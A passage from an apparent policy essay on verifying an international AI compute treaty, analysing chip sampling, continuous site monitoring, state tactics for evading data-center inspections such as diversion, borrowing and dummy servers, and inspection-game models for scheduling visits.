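Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests and delay-based checks as highly effective and the two video methods as moderately effective. A treaty inspectorate should probably reverse this order, because only the video methods can detect a short move within the country. The cheaper checks are still useful. A daily location check on every connected chip would make it difficult to smuggle chips abroad, and if hundreds of chips suddenly stopped responding, inspectors would know where to direct their next walkthrough or visit.

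All these checks start from a list of declared chips or sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

### Drawing chips instead of sites

Shavit's scheme is meant to detect forbidden training runs as well as missing chips. Each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) occasionally saves a copy of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and logs a short digital fingerprint of it. In every period, inspectors examine a random sample drawn from the owner's whole stock of chips, wherever they are. They check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for physical tampering. The owner then has to supply a training record that accounts for each fingerprint, in a form that keeps the data and the model secret.

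The number of chips that inspectors must examine in each period is:

s ≥ (m/T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = (H/(aTK)) × (1 − e^(−fm))

The letters, some of which differ from Shavit's, have these meanings:

- s is the number of chips in each period's sample, and m is the length of the period in days.
- p is the chance of detection that inspectors want.
- H is the size of the training run, in computing operations, and T is its length in days.
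- a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day, and K is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip logs per day.

The training run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so dividing by K gives the share of the stock that takes part. The term 1 − e^(−fm) is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one fingerprint during the period. Their product, q, is the chance that a randomly drawn chip carries evidence. The ratio of logarithms is the number of draws needed to find at least one such chip with probability p. The factor m/T reduces the sample for a long run because inspectors get several chances to detect the run.

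One row of Shavit's table covers a projected run of about 10^25 operations, called Chinchilla-280B after a language model from 2022. The table assumes H100 chips, a fingerprint every ten days on average, a 90% chance of detection and a period of 30 days.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Samples a year if the owner has 1,000 chips | If the owner has 100,000 | If the owner has 10 million |
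|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |

If the owner has 100,000 chips, the run needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8%, to finish in 30 days. Each of these has a 95% chance of having logged a fingerprint, so a randomly drawn chip has a 3.6% chance of providing evidence. Inspectors who draw about 63 chips a month therefore have a 90% chance of detecting the run. Slowing the run to use fewer chips hardly helps the owner, because inspectors draw again every month. Shavit calculates that it raises the chance of escape by less than 5%.

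This scheme's great advantage over a rotation of sites is that a chip does not become safer to misuse just after inspectors visit its building. It also suits a growing stock, since a new chip enters the draw as soon as it is registered. However, the scheme is hard to combine with a small quota of visits, because the number of samples depends on the share of chips that the violation uses, not on the number of sites. If the state in the illustration had 100,000 chips spread evenly over its 200 sites, 63 random chips would come from about 54 sites, so inspectors would need more visits in a month than their quota allows in a year. Even if large sites held 25 times as many chips as small ones and medium sites about six times as many, the sample would still come from about 41 sites.

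Shavit proposes letting owners send the chips to a neutral inspection center after removing storage and other sensitive parts. One inspector could then examine at least 1,000 chips a year, and about 232 inspectors could cover the world for runs of this size, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. Epoch AI's count of AI chips is already about twice that number, though many are weaker. The number of samples needed to find a run of fixed size grows in proportion to the world's total computing power.

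The full scheme isn't ready for use. It needs chips with secure logging, which many older chips lack. It also needs a way of checking training records that a determined government can't fool, which Shavit leaves as an open problem. The formula guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, although inspectors can allow for this by halving the limit in their calculation. Chips that do other scientific work would need an exemption until inspectors could distinguish that work from AI training. If several companies pooled their chips for one run, inspectors would have to sample the state's whole stock rather than each company's separately.

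A simpler version, which would need no new hardware, could start much earlier. Inspectors could draw chips from the whole register in the same way but check only that they exist and are where they should be. This would detect diversion but not forbidden training. It would require few visits if inspectors used directed walkthroughs for most of the sample.

### Continuous monitoring of a few sites

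*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to avoid gaps between inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would bring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. Large data centers would stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could require further consolidation. Chip use at every declared site would then be monitored continuously through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.

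The strongest argument for monitoring chips between visits is that counting them doesn't reveal what they are doing. Even if inspectors found every chip in place on every visit, a state could run a forbidden training job in between. According to the draft's commentary, chips that can reliably report their own use are an estimated two to five years away, and until then inspectors would have to be present continuously or confirm that the chips are switched off. Continuous monitoring would also solve the problem of turnover, because inspectors would see every chip arrive and leave, including those that stay only briefly.

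Governments already keep inspectors permanently at some commercial sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a government inspector is present. At two residents per site, ten large sites would need 20 people, and the 200 sites in the illustration would need 400, more than the IAEA's whole inspectorate in 2021. Watching around the clock could take many more inspectors per site, as it did at the Votkinsk missile factory, which had 30 Americans.

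Some states may refuse to consolidate their chips at a few large sites, because these are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. The draft counts this as an advantage, but the state itself would see it as a military weakness. Moving the chips could also take longer than 120 days, because the receiving sites might first need new buildings and power. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would want less intrusive monitoring of their own data centers, which the draft allows.

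Monitoring only a few sites continuously would also leave out much of the world's computing power. Even a permanent presence at every site in Epoch AI's database would probably miss about half of it, and rotating visits would still have to cover the rest. If separate staff continuously monitored the 10 large sites in the illustration, inspectors could use all 40 visits for the other 190 and complete that cycle in four years and nine months, compared with more than six years if they also visited the large sites yearly.

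Consolidating the smaller sites would help even more. If the state merged those 190 sites into 60, inspectors could visit all of them every 18 months. Even if they reshuffled the order each cycle, no site would wait more than three years between visits, so every chip that stayed four years would be there for at least one. Inspectors would also have to use some visits to check that the seals at the monitored sites are intact, the cameras still cover the exits and the host has not added a door.

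## What a state can do once a site has been inspected

A state always knows when inspectors last came to a site, because its own representatives escorted them. The inspectorate can keep the date of the next visit secret, but if it inspects sites in rotation, the state can infer a lot about that date from the last one. The chance of an inspection on any given day falls to near zero after a visit and rises only late in the cycle.

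Suppose visits to a site average five years apart. The day after a visit, the state moves some of the chips to a hidden building and brings them back a year later. A year is long enough to matter, since by Shavit's figures 314 H100 chips could finish a training run of about 10^25 operations in that time. The chance of a visit while the chips are away depends on how inspectors space their visits.

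If visits are exactly five years apart, the chance is zero. If the hazard is constant, the last visit reveals nothing, and the chance is 1 − e^(−1/5), or 18%. If inspectors pick one random date in each five-year cycle, the chance is only 2%. To see why, let C be the length of the cycle and d the length of the diversion. Let x be the time between the first visit and the end of its cycle, and y the time between the start of the next cycle and the second visit. Both x and y are equally likely to take any value from 0 to C, and inspectors come in time only if x + y is less than d. On a square with sides of length C, the points that meet this condition form a right triangle with two sides of length d. Dividing the area of the triangle by the area of the square gives, for any d up to C:

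Chance of a visit during the diversion = d²/2C²

With d = 1 and C = 5, this is 1/50.

| Length of the diversion | Visits exactly five years apart | One random date in each five-year cycle | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 year | 0 | 2% | 18% |
| 2 years | 0 | 8% | 33% |
| 3 years | 0 | 18% | 45% |
| 4 years | 0 | 32% | 55% |

Inspectors make the same number of visits under all three schedules. If the state had to start its one-year diversion without knowing the date of the last visit, the chance of an inspection during the diversion would be 20% under the first schedule, 20% under the second and 18% under the third. Knowing the date therefore removes all of the risk under the first schedule, nine-tenths of it under the second and none under the third.

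A state that knows when each cycle ends can do better than the 2% average. A site visited in the first four years of a cycle cannot get another visit within 12 months, so only sites visited in the fifth year carry any risk, about 10% on average. In the 200-site illustration, the state could choose among 160 sites with no risk.

A fresh draw each January has a milder form of the same weakness. If inspectors visit each site at most once a year, a site they visit in March cannot be inspected again until the following January. The chance of a visit during the one-year diversion is then 10% instead of 18%.

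The difference between the schedules grows if the state needs chips from several sites. If it takes chips from five sites for a year, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them during that time is 63% with a constant hazard and still zero with fixed gaps.

### Chips that return before the next visit

If the state returns the chips before the next count, inspectors will find nothing missing. The obvious obstacle is having to move the chips twice. If each move put them out of use for a month, the two moves would take up a sixth of a one-year gap between inspections but only about 3% of a five-year gap, so longer gaps make moving the chips more worthwhile.

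Nuclear inspectors visit more often where a violation would take less time. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines "conversion time" as the time a state would need to turn a given material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium.

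The equivalent for AI chips would be the time a state needs to move them and finish a forbidden training run. If that is about a year, a five-year gap is much too long, and visiting all 200 sites once a year would take five times the quota in the illustration. It is probably cheaper to make sure there is a record of any chips' absence. Exit cameras would record the chips leaving and returning, and daily location checks or random return requests might reveal the absence while it lasts. With a reliable record, inspectors would discover the diversion at their next visit even if every chip was back in its rack.

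Inspectors might discover a violation several years late. If they visit in year five and learn from camera footage that 10,000 chips were away from the site in year one, they can report the violation, but the state will already have trained its model. Records that inspectors can read only on site make it riskier for a state to cheat during a long gap between inspections, but they don't make detection timely. The footage should therefore go to the inspectorate continuously where the host allows it.

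Large sites with yearly visits have the same problem to a lesser degree. If inspectors pick one random date in each calendar year, the formula above gives a 12.5% chance of a visit during a six-month diversion.

### Counting the same chips twice

A state can also use chips from a site that inspectors have already visited to fill gaps at a site they have yet to visit. Suppose sites A and B have 10,000 registered chips each, but the state has sent B's chips to a hidden building. Inspectors visit A in the first year. Shortly before they visit B in the third year, the state moves A's chips there. Inspectors find 10,000 chips at each site, although the two sites now have only 10,000 in total.

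The IAEA's glossary lists "borrowing" as a method of concealment, in which a state brings in nuclear material from its other facilities for the duration of an inspection to replace what it has diverted. The glossary also describes safeguards approaches that cover a group of facilities together, such as all those of one type, or cover all material of one category across several accounting areas. Data center inspectors could similarly treat all of a state's chips of one model as a single stock, and plan their checks to account for the whole stock as of one date.

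Serial numbers are the first defense. A's chips don't carry the numbers on B's register, so even a small sample at B would expose the trick. The state could get around this by giving arriving inspectors a false register that lists A's chips as B's. Inspectors would then have to compare what they saw at B with what they saw at A two years earlier.

Comparing samples works poorly unless the samples are large. If inspectors read s serial numbers at each site and the same N chips were present both times, s²/N chips will appear in both samples on average.

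| Serial numbers read at each site | Expected matches among 10,000 chips | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 9 | More than 99.9% |

Inspectors who check a sample of 29 chips, enough to reveal that a tenth are missing, would usually miss the borrowing. They can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the full register for every site and updating all the copies on the same dates. A computer can then look for serial numbers that appear at two sites at once. If a chip at B was listed at A in an earlier register, there should be a recorded transfer to explain the move. This comparison takes almost no effort and requires no visits.

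The state's remaining option is to put B's serial numbers on A's chips. Avellar and Grunewald accept that serial numbers on chips and racks might be forgeable. They suggest using the numbers as a quick screen, then verifying a chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key while the chip is switched on. The key check takes longer, so inspectors would probably do it for only part of the sample.

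Simultaneous visits don't depend on labels, because a chip can't be in two places on the same day, but they only work if inspectors choose the right pair of sites. If a single lender is hidden among the other 199 sites, one extra visit to a random site has a 0.5% chance of finding it, and that visit counts against the quota. Inspectors can improve the odds by considering only sites that have the same model of chip, are within a few days' drive and have recently had a visit. If that leaves 10 candidates, the chance rises to 10%.

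Video greatly reduces the number of visits this takes. The state has to move A's chips before the inspectors reach B, so the inspectors can wait until they are inside B and then name five of the 10 candidates for an immediate directed video walkthrough. This has a 50% chance of finding the lender and uses only one visit from the quota. But it would disrupt work at five other sites, so a treaty would need to allow it explicitly.

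Inspectors have to reach the sites at nearly the same time, because the first arrival warns everyone else. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, measured the effect of such warnings on restaurants in Los Angeles County. Hotels, grocery stores and food courts often contain several separate food businesses, and health inspectors sometimes visit more than one of them on the same day. Once the first inspection starts, the other businesses may hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske compared the results of 1,913 businesses on such days with their results on days when each was the only one inspected at its location. Across 9,545 inspections, inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when they inspected a business alone. The true effect is probably larger, because the same-day group includes the businesses that inspectors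 reached first, which had no warning.

Staff can improve a kitchen in an hour, but an operator cannot move thousands of chips that quickly. A few hours might still be enough to lock a room, alter a register or prepare a convincing video feed. The finding is therefore a reason to start the walkthroughs as soon as the physical visit begins, and not to visit neighboring sites one after another.

### Replicas in place of chips

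A state may not need to borrow real chips if fake ones can fool inspectors. The IAEA glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among its examples of concealment, and American prosecutors describe a similar tactic involving AI servers.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user, while a logistics firm repackaged servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. When the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the equipment, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, or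 non-working replicas, where the Southeast Asian company was supposed to be storing the real ones. An audit in August 2025 produced photographs of some of the dummies.

Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared when the Commerce Department did its own inspection. Before the officer arrived, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then packing the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment dates this to December 2025 and accuses contractor Ting-Wei Sun of making false statements to the officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

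Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The details of the staging therefore remain allegations against Liaw and Chang. Super Micro is not a defendant.

If the account is right, the same fake servers were used in two inspections four months apart. The company's auditors and the government's inspectors could have noticed this if they had marked the equipment and shared their records. The scheme also depended on advance notice, which inspectors normally give before American end-use checks. It took place in warehouses, where servers aren't expected to be running. Faking servers would be much harder in a working data center, where each rack draws power and gives off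 heat.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet against a list the company sent in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs of tampered labels. A treaty could add a rule that inspectors pick a few boxed servers from every storage room they visit and have staff connect and start them, since stored chips are the easiest to fake.

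### Working out which sites remain

Under a rotation, the state also learns something from every visit about the sites inspectors have not yet reached. In the 200-site illustration, the number of sites still to be inspected falls by 40 each year while the number of visits stays the same.

| Year of the cycle | Sites still due at the start of the year | Chance that a given one of them gets its visit that year |
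|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 160 | 25% |
| 3 | 120 | 33% |
| 4 | 80 | 50% |
| 5 | 40 | 100% |

By the start of the fifth year, the state knows which 40 sites inspectors will visit, although it doesn't know the dates. It can return diverted chips to those sites, or borrow replacements, well before inspectors give notice of a visit. Short notice therefore does little to prevent borrowing at the end of a cycle, though it is otherwise a good defense.

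A state can learn even more from balanced panels. Each year's panel contains exactly one site from each run of five neighboring entries. If the state can reconstruct the runs, then after a visit to one site in March it knows that inspectors won't visit the other four before January. If each panel has two large sites, the state also knows that once inspectors have visited both, they won't visit another large site that year. Inspectors can make the runs harder to reconstruct by keeping the sorting order secret and starting the first run at a random point in the list. They can also let the number of large sites vary a little from year to year, though this makes the panels somewhat less balanced.

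If one inspectorate covers many states, it can make elimination harder by not fixing each state's share of the yearly visits. A state that has had 30 visits by October then doesn't know whether to expect 10 more or none. This helps only in the early years of the cycle, because inspectors who have promised to see every site by the end must still visit all those that remain.

A state can rule out sites that have been inspected because a pure rotation never returns to a site before the cycle ends. This stops working only if inspectors revisit some sites during the cycle, so that every site is always a candidate for the next visit.

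### Sensitive work at sites just inspected

A state might also leave all its chips in place and, in the months after a visit, use them for work that the treaty forbids. It has a reason to wait until then only if the visit could reveal how the chips are being used, for example because inspectors read logs, examine network cables or talk to staff. If inspectors only count chips, the state can run a forbidden training job as safely on the day of the visit as on any other day.

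The solution is again to look for evidence that lasts until the next visit. The fingerprint logs in Shavit's scheme would provide it, because an inspector can use them to learn about work a chip did months earlier. To cover the whole period between visits, chips would have to keep their logs for at least as long as the longest gap, which is almost ten years in a reshuffled five-year cycle. Many chips will have left the site by then, so inspectors would also need to read the logs of a sample of departing chips at each refresh or closure.

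Until chips keep such logs, inspectors should watch the sites where a forbidden run is most likely. A large run is easiest at a large site, and a state would be most tempted to use one that inspectors have just visited. This is another reason to monitor the largest sites continuously instead of visiting them yearly, or at least to follow some yearly visits with a second one a few weeks later.

### Evidence from other inspections

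No one can yet observe how states behave between data center inspections, but researchers have studied how businesses respond to inspections they can partly predict. The most detailed evidence comes from *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026), which examines American nursing homes. State inspectors must visit each home unannounced at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A home's weekly chance of inspection is close to zero for about 35 weeks after an inspection and then rises steeply.

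Most studies of inspections measure compliance only on the day inspectors arrive. Nursing homes are unusual because they report daily staffing from their payrolls. Gandhi and colleagues built a weekly index of effort from these figures for 2017 to 2019 and data on the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. They then compared each home's effort at different points in the inspection cycle.

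Homes' effort jumped during the inspection. It then fell steadily but stayed above its mid-cycle level for about 20 weeks, the period when inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its violations. After that, effort remained low until the chance of another inspection began to rise. Patients' chances of survival followed the same pattern, and the mix of patients did not change enough to explain it. In states with shorter inspection cycles, homes raised their effort sooner, which is good evidence that they were responding to the timing of inspections.

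The study then used a model of the homes' behavior to simulate other schedules:

| Schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 53 weeks between inspections | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance of inspection every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Current timing with 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

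In the last column, 100% would mean that the regulator always knew each home's quality exactly. Making inspections fully unpredictable saves about 10% more lives, as much as making 10% more inspections with the current timing. But the regulator has 2.7% less information in an average week, because some homes go a long time without an inspection.

A moderate risk every week produces more effort on average than a high risk in a few weeks and almost none in the rest. This is because a small rise in risk from near zero clearly increases effort, while further rises add less and less.

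Inspection timing is often predictable. Gandhi and colleagues plot how the chance of an inspection changes with the time since the last one in nine American systems, covering nursing homes, New York City restaurants, mines, two kinds of subsidized housing, and makers of biological products, tobacco, drugs, and food and cosmetics. In all nine, the time since the last inspection is a strong predictor of whether the next is close. They measure the response to this timing only for nursing homes, however, so their evidence from the other eight shows only that businesses could exploit it.

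Evidence from American hazardous-waste facilities suggests that a regulator can run a large inspection program without an obvious rhythm. Stafford (2013), in *How predictable are environmental compliance inspections?*, tried several statistical models on inspections of these facilities. The best compromise between accuracy and simplicity was an exponential model, in which the chance of an inspection does not depend on the time since the last one. Even that model could not accurately predict the timing of most inspections. A facility's manager, however, may know things that the models left out, such as local inspectors' habits.

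Gandhi and colleagues cite a similar study of air pollution, Zou (2021), which used satellite measurements to identify violations of the US Clean Air Act on days when the official monitors were not recording. Like the daily payrolls for nursing homes, these measurements did not depend on the inspection schedule.

### From nursing homes to states

The nursing home study supports the claim that organizations notice when inspections are unlikely and change their behavior, but its 10% figure should not be applied to data centers. A nursing home can cut a few shifts this week and restore them next month, while a state that diverts chips has to move heavy equipment past guards and cameras and needs a second building with enough power and cooling to run the chips. Satellites may detect the building, and employees may disclose the diversion. These obstacles and risks make small, casual violations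 after each visit much less likely than in nursing homes.

Other differences make the problem worse. A state can see the dates of all 200 visits and coordinate what happens at every site, whereas nursing homes have many separate owners. Unlike a borrowed nurse, a borrowed chip can cover for a missing one two years later. Nursing homes have about 35 weeks of low inspection risk, but a fixed five-year rotation gives a state almost five years, long enough to justify building a hidden site.

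A state may instead accept any chance of a visit below some limit and none above it. Under a constant hazard, a one-year diversion carries an 18% risk of a visit at every site, which is enough to deter a state with a 10% limit but not one with a 30% limit. A fixed rotation deters both states, but only at the 40 sites due for a visit that year. Unpredictable visits therefore work better against a cautious state than against a reckless one, unless the reckless state needs chips from several sites at once.

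The estimate of how much information irregular timing loses is also hard to apply to data centers. In the nursing home model, about half of the differences in quality are permanent, and what an inspection reveals about the rest loses half its value in about six weeks. Irregular timing loses little because most of that information is out of date by the middle of the cycle anyway. Findings about a fast-growing data center also age quickly, so irregular timing may lose little there too. But the measure gives no special weight to having seen every site at least once, which is the main promise of a rotation. Fully random visits would not guarantee this, and a treaty's members might care about that guarantee far more than about a small loss of average information.

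Nobody has measured how a state's use of its chips changes after an inspection. An inspectorate could start collecting this evidence in its first cycle if the treaty gave it regular location checks and records of transfers. It would compare how often chips went offline or changed sites in the six months after a visit with how often they did so in other months. A rise after visits would not by itself prove diversion, because operators might have put off maintenance until the inspectors left, but it would show where to send the next unexpected visit.

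## Keeping visits unpredictable without losing the guarantee

A constant inspection hazard leaves the state no safe period after a visit, but it does not limit how long a site can go without one. If visits to a site average five years apart, the chance that a gap exceeds t years is e^(−t/5). About 13.5% of gaps last more than ten years, and 1.8% more than twenty. On a list of 200 sites, the longest current wait would average about 29 years.

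A maximum gap between visits has the opposite weakness. If the rules allow ten years and a site has gone nine years and eleven months without a visit, the host knows that inspectors will come within the next month. Using visits to meet these deadlines also leaves inspectors with fewer for surprise returns to recently inspected sites.

### Splitting the quota

The simplest compromise divides the visit quota n into two parts. Inspectors use R visits a year to work through the list of N sites in a fixed order. They use the other S visits, the revisit reserve, on sites drawn at random from the whole list, whatever the date of their last visit. The rotation reaches every site once in N/R years, which is the maximum gap G. The reserve gives every site a yearly chance h = S/N of a random visit. Since R + S = n, dividing by N gives:

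1/G + h = n/N

For 200 sites and 40 visits, the right-hand side is 0.2. The last column of the table shows the maximum gap when random visits also count toward the rotation, a variant explained below.

| Random visits (S) | Rotation visits (R) | Yearly chance of a random visit (h) | Maximum gap (G) | Maximum gap if random visits count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 30 | 5% | 6.7 years | 5.8 years |
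| 20 | 20 | 10% | 10 years | 6.9 years |
| 30 | 10 | 15% | 20 years | 9.2 years |

Each further increase in the reserve lengthens the maximum gap by more than the last. The first ten random visits add 1.7 years, the next ten add 3.3 years and the ten after that add 10 years. A small reserve therefore lengthens the gap only slightly, and it deters more than its size suggests when a violation involves several sites. With h at 10%, if a state takes chips from five recently visited sites for a year, there is about a 41% chance that inspectors draw at least one of those sites.

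So far a random visit has made no difference to a site's place in the rotation, so inspectors may return on schedule a month after drawing the same site from the reserve. They can avoid this waste by restarting a site's clock after every visit and using the rotation visits on whichever sites have waited longest. A site then reaches the deadline only if the reserve has missed it for G years, which has a probability of about e^(−hG). The average gap becomes (1 − e^(−hG))/h, and the quota has to satisfy:

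n/N = h / (1 − e^(−hG))

With 20 random visits, this shortens the maximum gap from 10 years to 6.9 without making visits more predictable. No schedule can guarantee both this maximum gap and this level of unpredictability with fewer visits. If the hazard never falls below h, the share of sites still waiting after t years can't exceed e^(−ht). The average gap therefore can't exceed the area under that curve up to the maximum gap G, which is (1 − e^(−hG))/h.

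I expect a treaty to promise a maximum gap between visits slightly longer than the calculated one, because the number of random visits that fall on nearly due sites varies by chance. A random visit can reset the deadline for a site's next visit only if it is as thorough as a rotation visit.

Inspectors should draw the reserve visits from the full list of sites, because leaving out recently visited ones would recreate the safe period that the reserve is meant to remove. They should make a new draw at least every quarter, since a yearly draw leaves a visited site safe until January. If the state knows that the reserve is exactly 20 visits, it will know after the twentieth that no more are coming that year. To avoid this, inspectors can keep one or two visits for late December or carry some over to the next year.

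Nuclear inspectors have planned a similar split. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger 2010), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an IAEA proposal for stores of spent nuclear fuel in Germany. Each store would have one full inventory check a year and a 20% chance of an additional random inspection at 24 hours' notice. In the notation above, G is one year and h is 20%, so each site needs an average of 1.2 visits a year. The same schedule for 200 data centers would take 240 visits a year, six times the quota in the illustration. According to the study, the official documents give no reason for choosing 20%.

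### Violators who can or cannot see the visits

Since the Cold War, mathematicians have used models called inspection games to study whether the benefits of random timing outweigh its drawbacks. In these models, an inspector and a potential violator each choose their best plan, knowing that the other will do the same. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sorts the models partly by whether the violator can observe inspections while planning a violation.

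Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, considers a violator who cannot observe inspections. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections within a fixed period and wants to detect a violation as soon as possible. The loss grows with the delay in detection, and the inspector looks for the randomized schedule that minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

Suppose a year ends with a full count, and the inspector makes one surprise visit before then. The best plan is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and visit when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. All visits then fall in the first 63% of the year, because the final count will soon catch any violation that starts later. A violation goes undetected for 1/e of a year on average, or about 4.4 months, no matter when in that window it starts.

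Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) also solve the game for an operator who sees each visit and can wait for it to end. The best times for such an operator to start a violation are the beginning of the year and right after the surprise visit. A violation started at the beginning of the year lasts until the visit, and one started after the visit lasts until the final count. If the visit comes in the middle of the year, either violation lasts six months, and moving the visit in either direction would lengthen one of them. With more visits, it is best to space them evenly. Two visits in a year reduce the average detection time to four months, compared with 2.6 months if the operator can't see them.

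These results assume that every inspection detects an ongoing violation. If the single visit has a 50% chance of missing it, the best time for an observable visit is earlier, at four months into the year, and the expected detection time rises to eight months. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extend Diamond's single-inspection model to inspections that can give wrong results.

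The inspector can announce the evenly spaced dates in advance without losing anything. A random date with the same average works equally well, but no better. Avenhaus and Krieger recommend this plan to authorities that want to be cautious, though they admit it is an odd conclusion for a study of unannounced inspections.

In a five-year rotation, visits to a site average five years apart, so a state that starts a violation just after one visit will wait five years on average for the next, whether the dates are fixed or random. Randomness only changes how much the wait varies.

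These models assume that a violation continues until inspectors find it. If that were always true, their results would be a strong argument against a revisit reserve. But a state that diverts its own chips for a year and then returns them may finish long before inspectors would arrive on average, so the chance of an early visit matters much more than the average delay. Diamond's model fits checks that the host can't see, such as satellite images or a review of stored camera footage, better than it fits escorted visits.

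Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, use a different goal that suits temporary violations better. Inspectors succeed only if they detect the violation within a "critical time", the longest delay that still serves the purpose of the agreement. The 2010 study compares this goal with early detection in a small game with three possible inspection dates and one visit, where neither side sees the other's choice in advance. The inspector should choose the dates with these probabilities:

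| Goal | First date | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect as early as possible on average | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Detect within the critical time | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a critical time, the visit is equally likely on every date. Under the study's assumed payoffs, a plan that deters a violator in the critical-time game also deters one in the average-detection-time game. The study nevertheless favors average detection time for nuclear inspections, partly because the international community reacts so slowly to a detected violation that it is hard to justify a strict limit based on a few weeks' difference. I think the critical time is the better goal for forbidden AI training, because once the run is finished, the state has the model and can copy the weights before anyone reacts.

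*Recursive inspection games* models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The violator observes the inspections and can violate repeatedly until caught, with rewards that vary from one violation to the next. Under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because inspectors wouldn't know that number. But a violator who can see inspections may also count them, and once they run out, every remaining period is safe for the violator. This is a reason not to give each site a fixed allowance of visits.

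Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced interim inspections*, compare an inspector who chooses two inspection dates at the start of the year with one who decides on them as the year goes on. Both arrive at the same inspection strategy and the same payoffs. So an inspectorate could probably book staff and travel in advance, as long as it kept the dates secret.

None of these games models a state with anywhere near 200 sites. Most consider a single facility and a single violation. The 2010 study sketched a version for Germany's 16 stores, with four inspections a year and three possible dates at each store, which gave the inspector 193,860 possible plans. The study described that game as too large to solve with standard techniques and worked through a two-store version instead. A state with many sites can also violate at several of them at once, or at none, and can use visits to one site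 to decide when to act at another.

### Does a violation leave lasting evidence?

Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, give a more precise answer by modeling what happens to a project while its operator misbehaves. A principal, such as an investor or regulator, hires an agent for a long project. At each moment the agent secretly works or shirks. Work can produce a breakthrough, shirking can cause a breakdown, and either event ends the project. The principal commits to a plan of costly inspections and ends the project if the agent fails one. The principal wants the cheapest plan that keeps the agent working throughout.

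If every inspection reveals all past shirking, the best timing depends on which event the agent's work affects more:

- If work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as at a start-up, inspections at regular intervals are best.
- If work mainly prevents breakdowns, as at a nuclear plant, inspections with a constant hazard are best.
- If the two effects are equal, regular and random inspections cost the same.

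The best timing depends on how long a shirking agent expects the project to last. An entrepreneur who shirks delays the breakthrough that would end the project, so he will probably still be there when a distant inspection comes. A single scheduled date is therefore enough to deter him, at the lowest cost. A careless plant operator may have a breakdown that ends the project long before a distant inspection, so that inspection does little to deter him, and some inspections need to come soon. But if they all came soon, or if they became less likely after the first few months, he could wait out that period and then shirk. The chance of an inspection therefore has to stay constant over time.

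A treaty resembles the second case more than the first. Between inspections, a cheating state fears exposure by a whistleblower, a satellite or a foreign intelligence service, which corresponds to a breakdown in the model. But if such exposure were very unlikely and inspections always revealed past diversions, random visits would have no advantage in the model. With complete camera footage and tamper-proof logs, a predictable rotation could deter cheating about as well as a random one.

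The conclusion changes without such records, because a state could then remove chips and put them back before a count. Ball and Knoepfle consider a similar case, in which an agent can erase the evidence of past shirking by working again. If recovery is quick, the agent can shirk for most of the interval, behave well just before a scheduled inspection and pass, so random inspections are best. The weaker the records between visits, the larger the revisit reserve should be.

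The model's assumption about punishment transfers least well. The principal can end the project after one failed inspection, whereas an inspectorate can only report a state to the treaty's governing body, whose members may disagree about the evidence or the response. The agent also runs only one project, so it can't hide shirking there by borrowing from another.

### Inspecting for deterrence and for information

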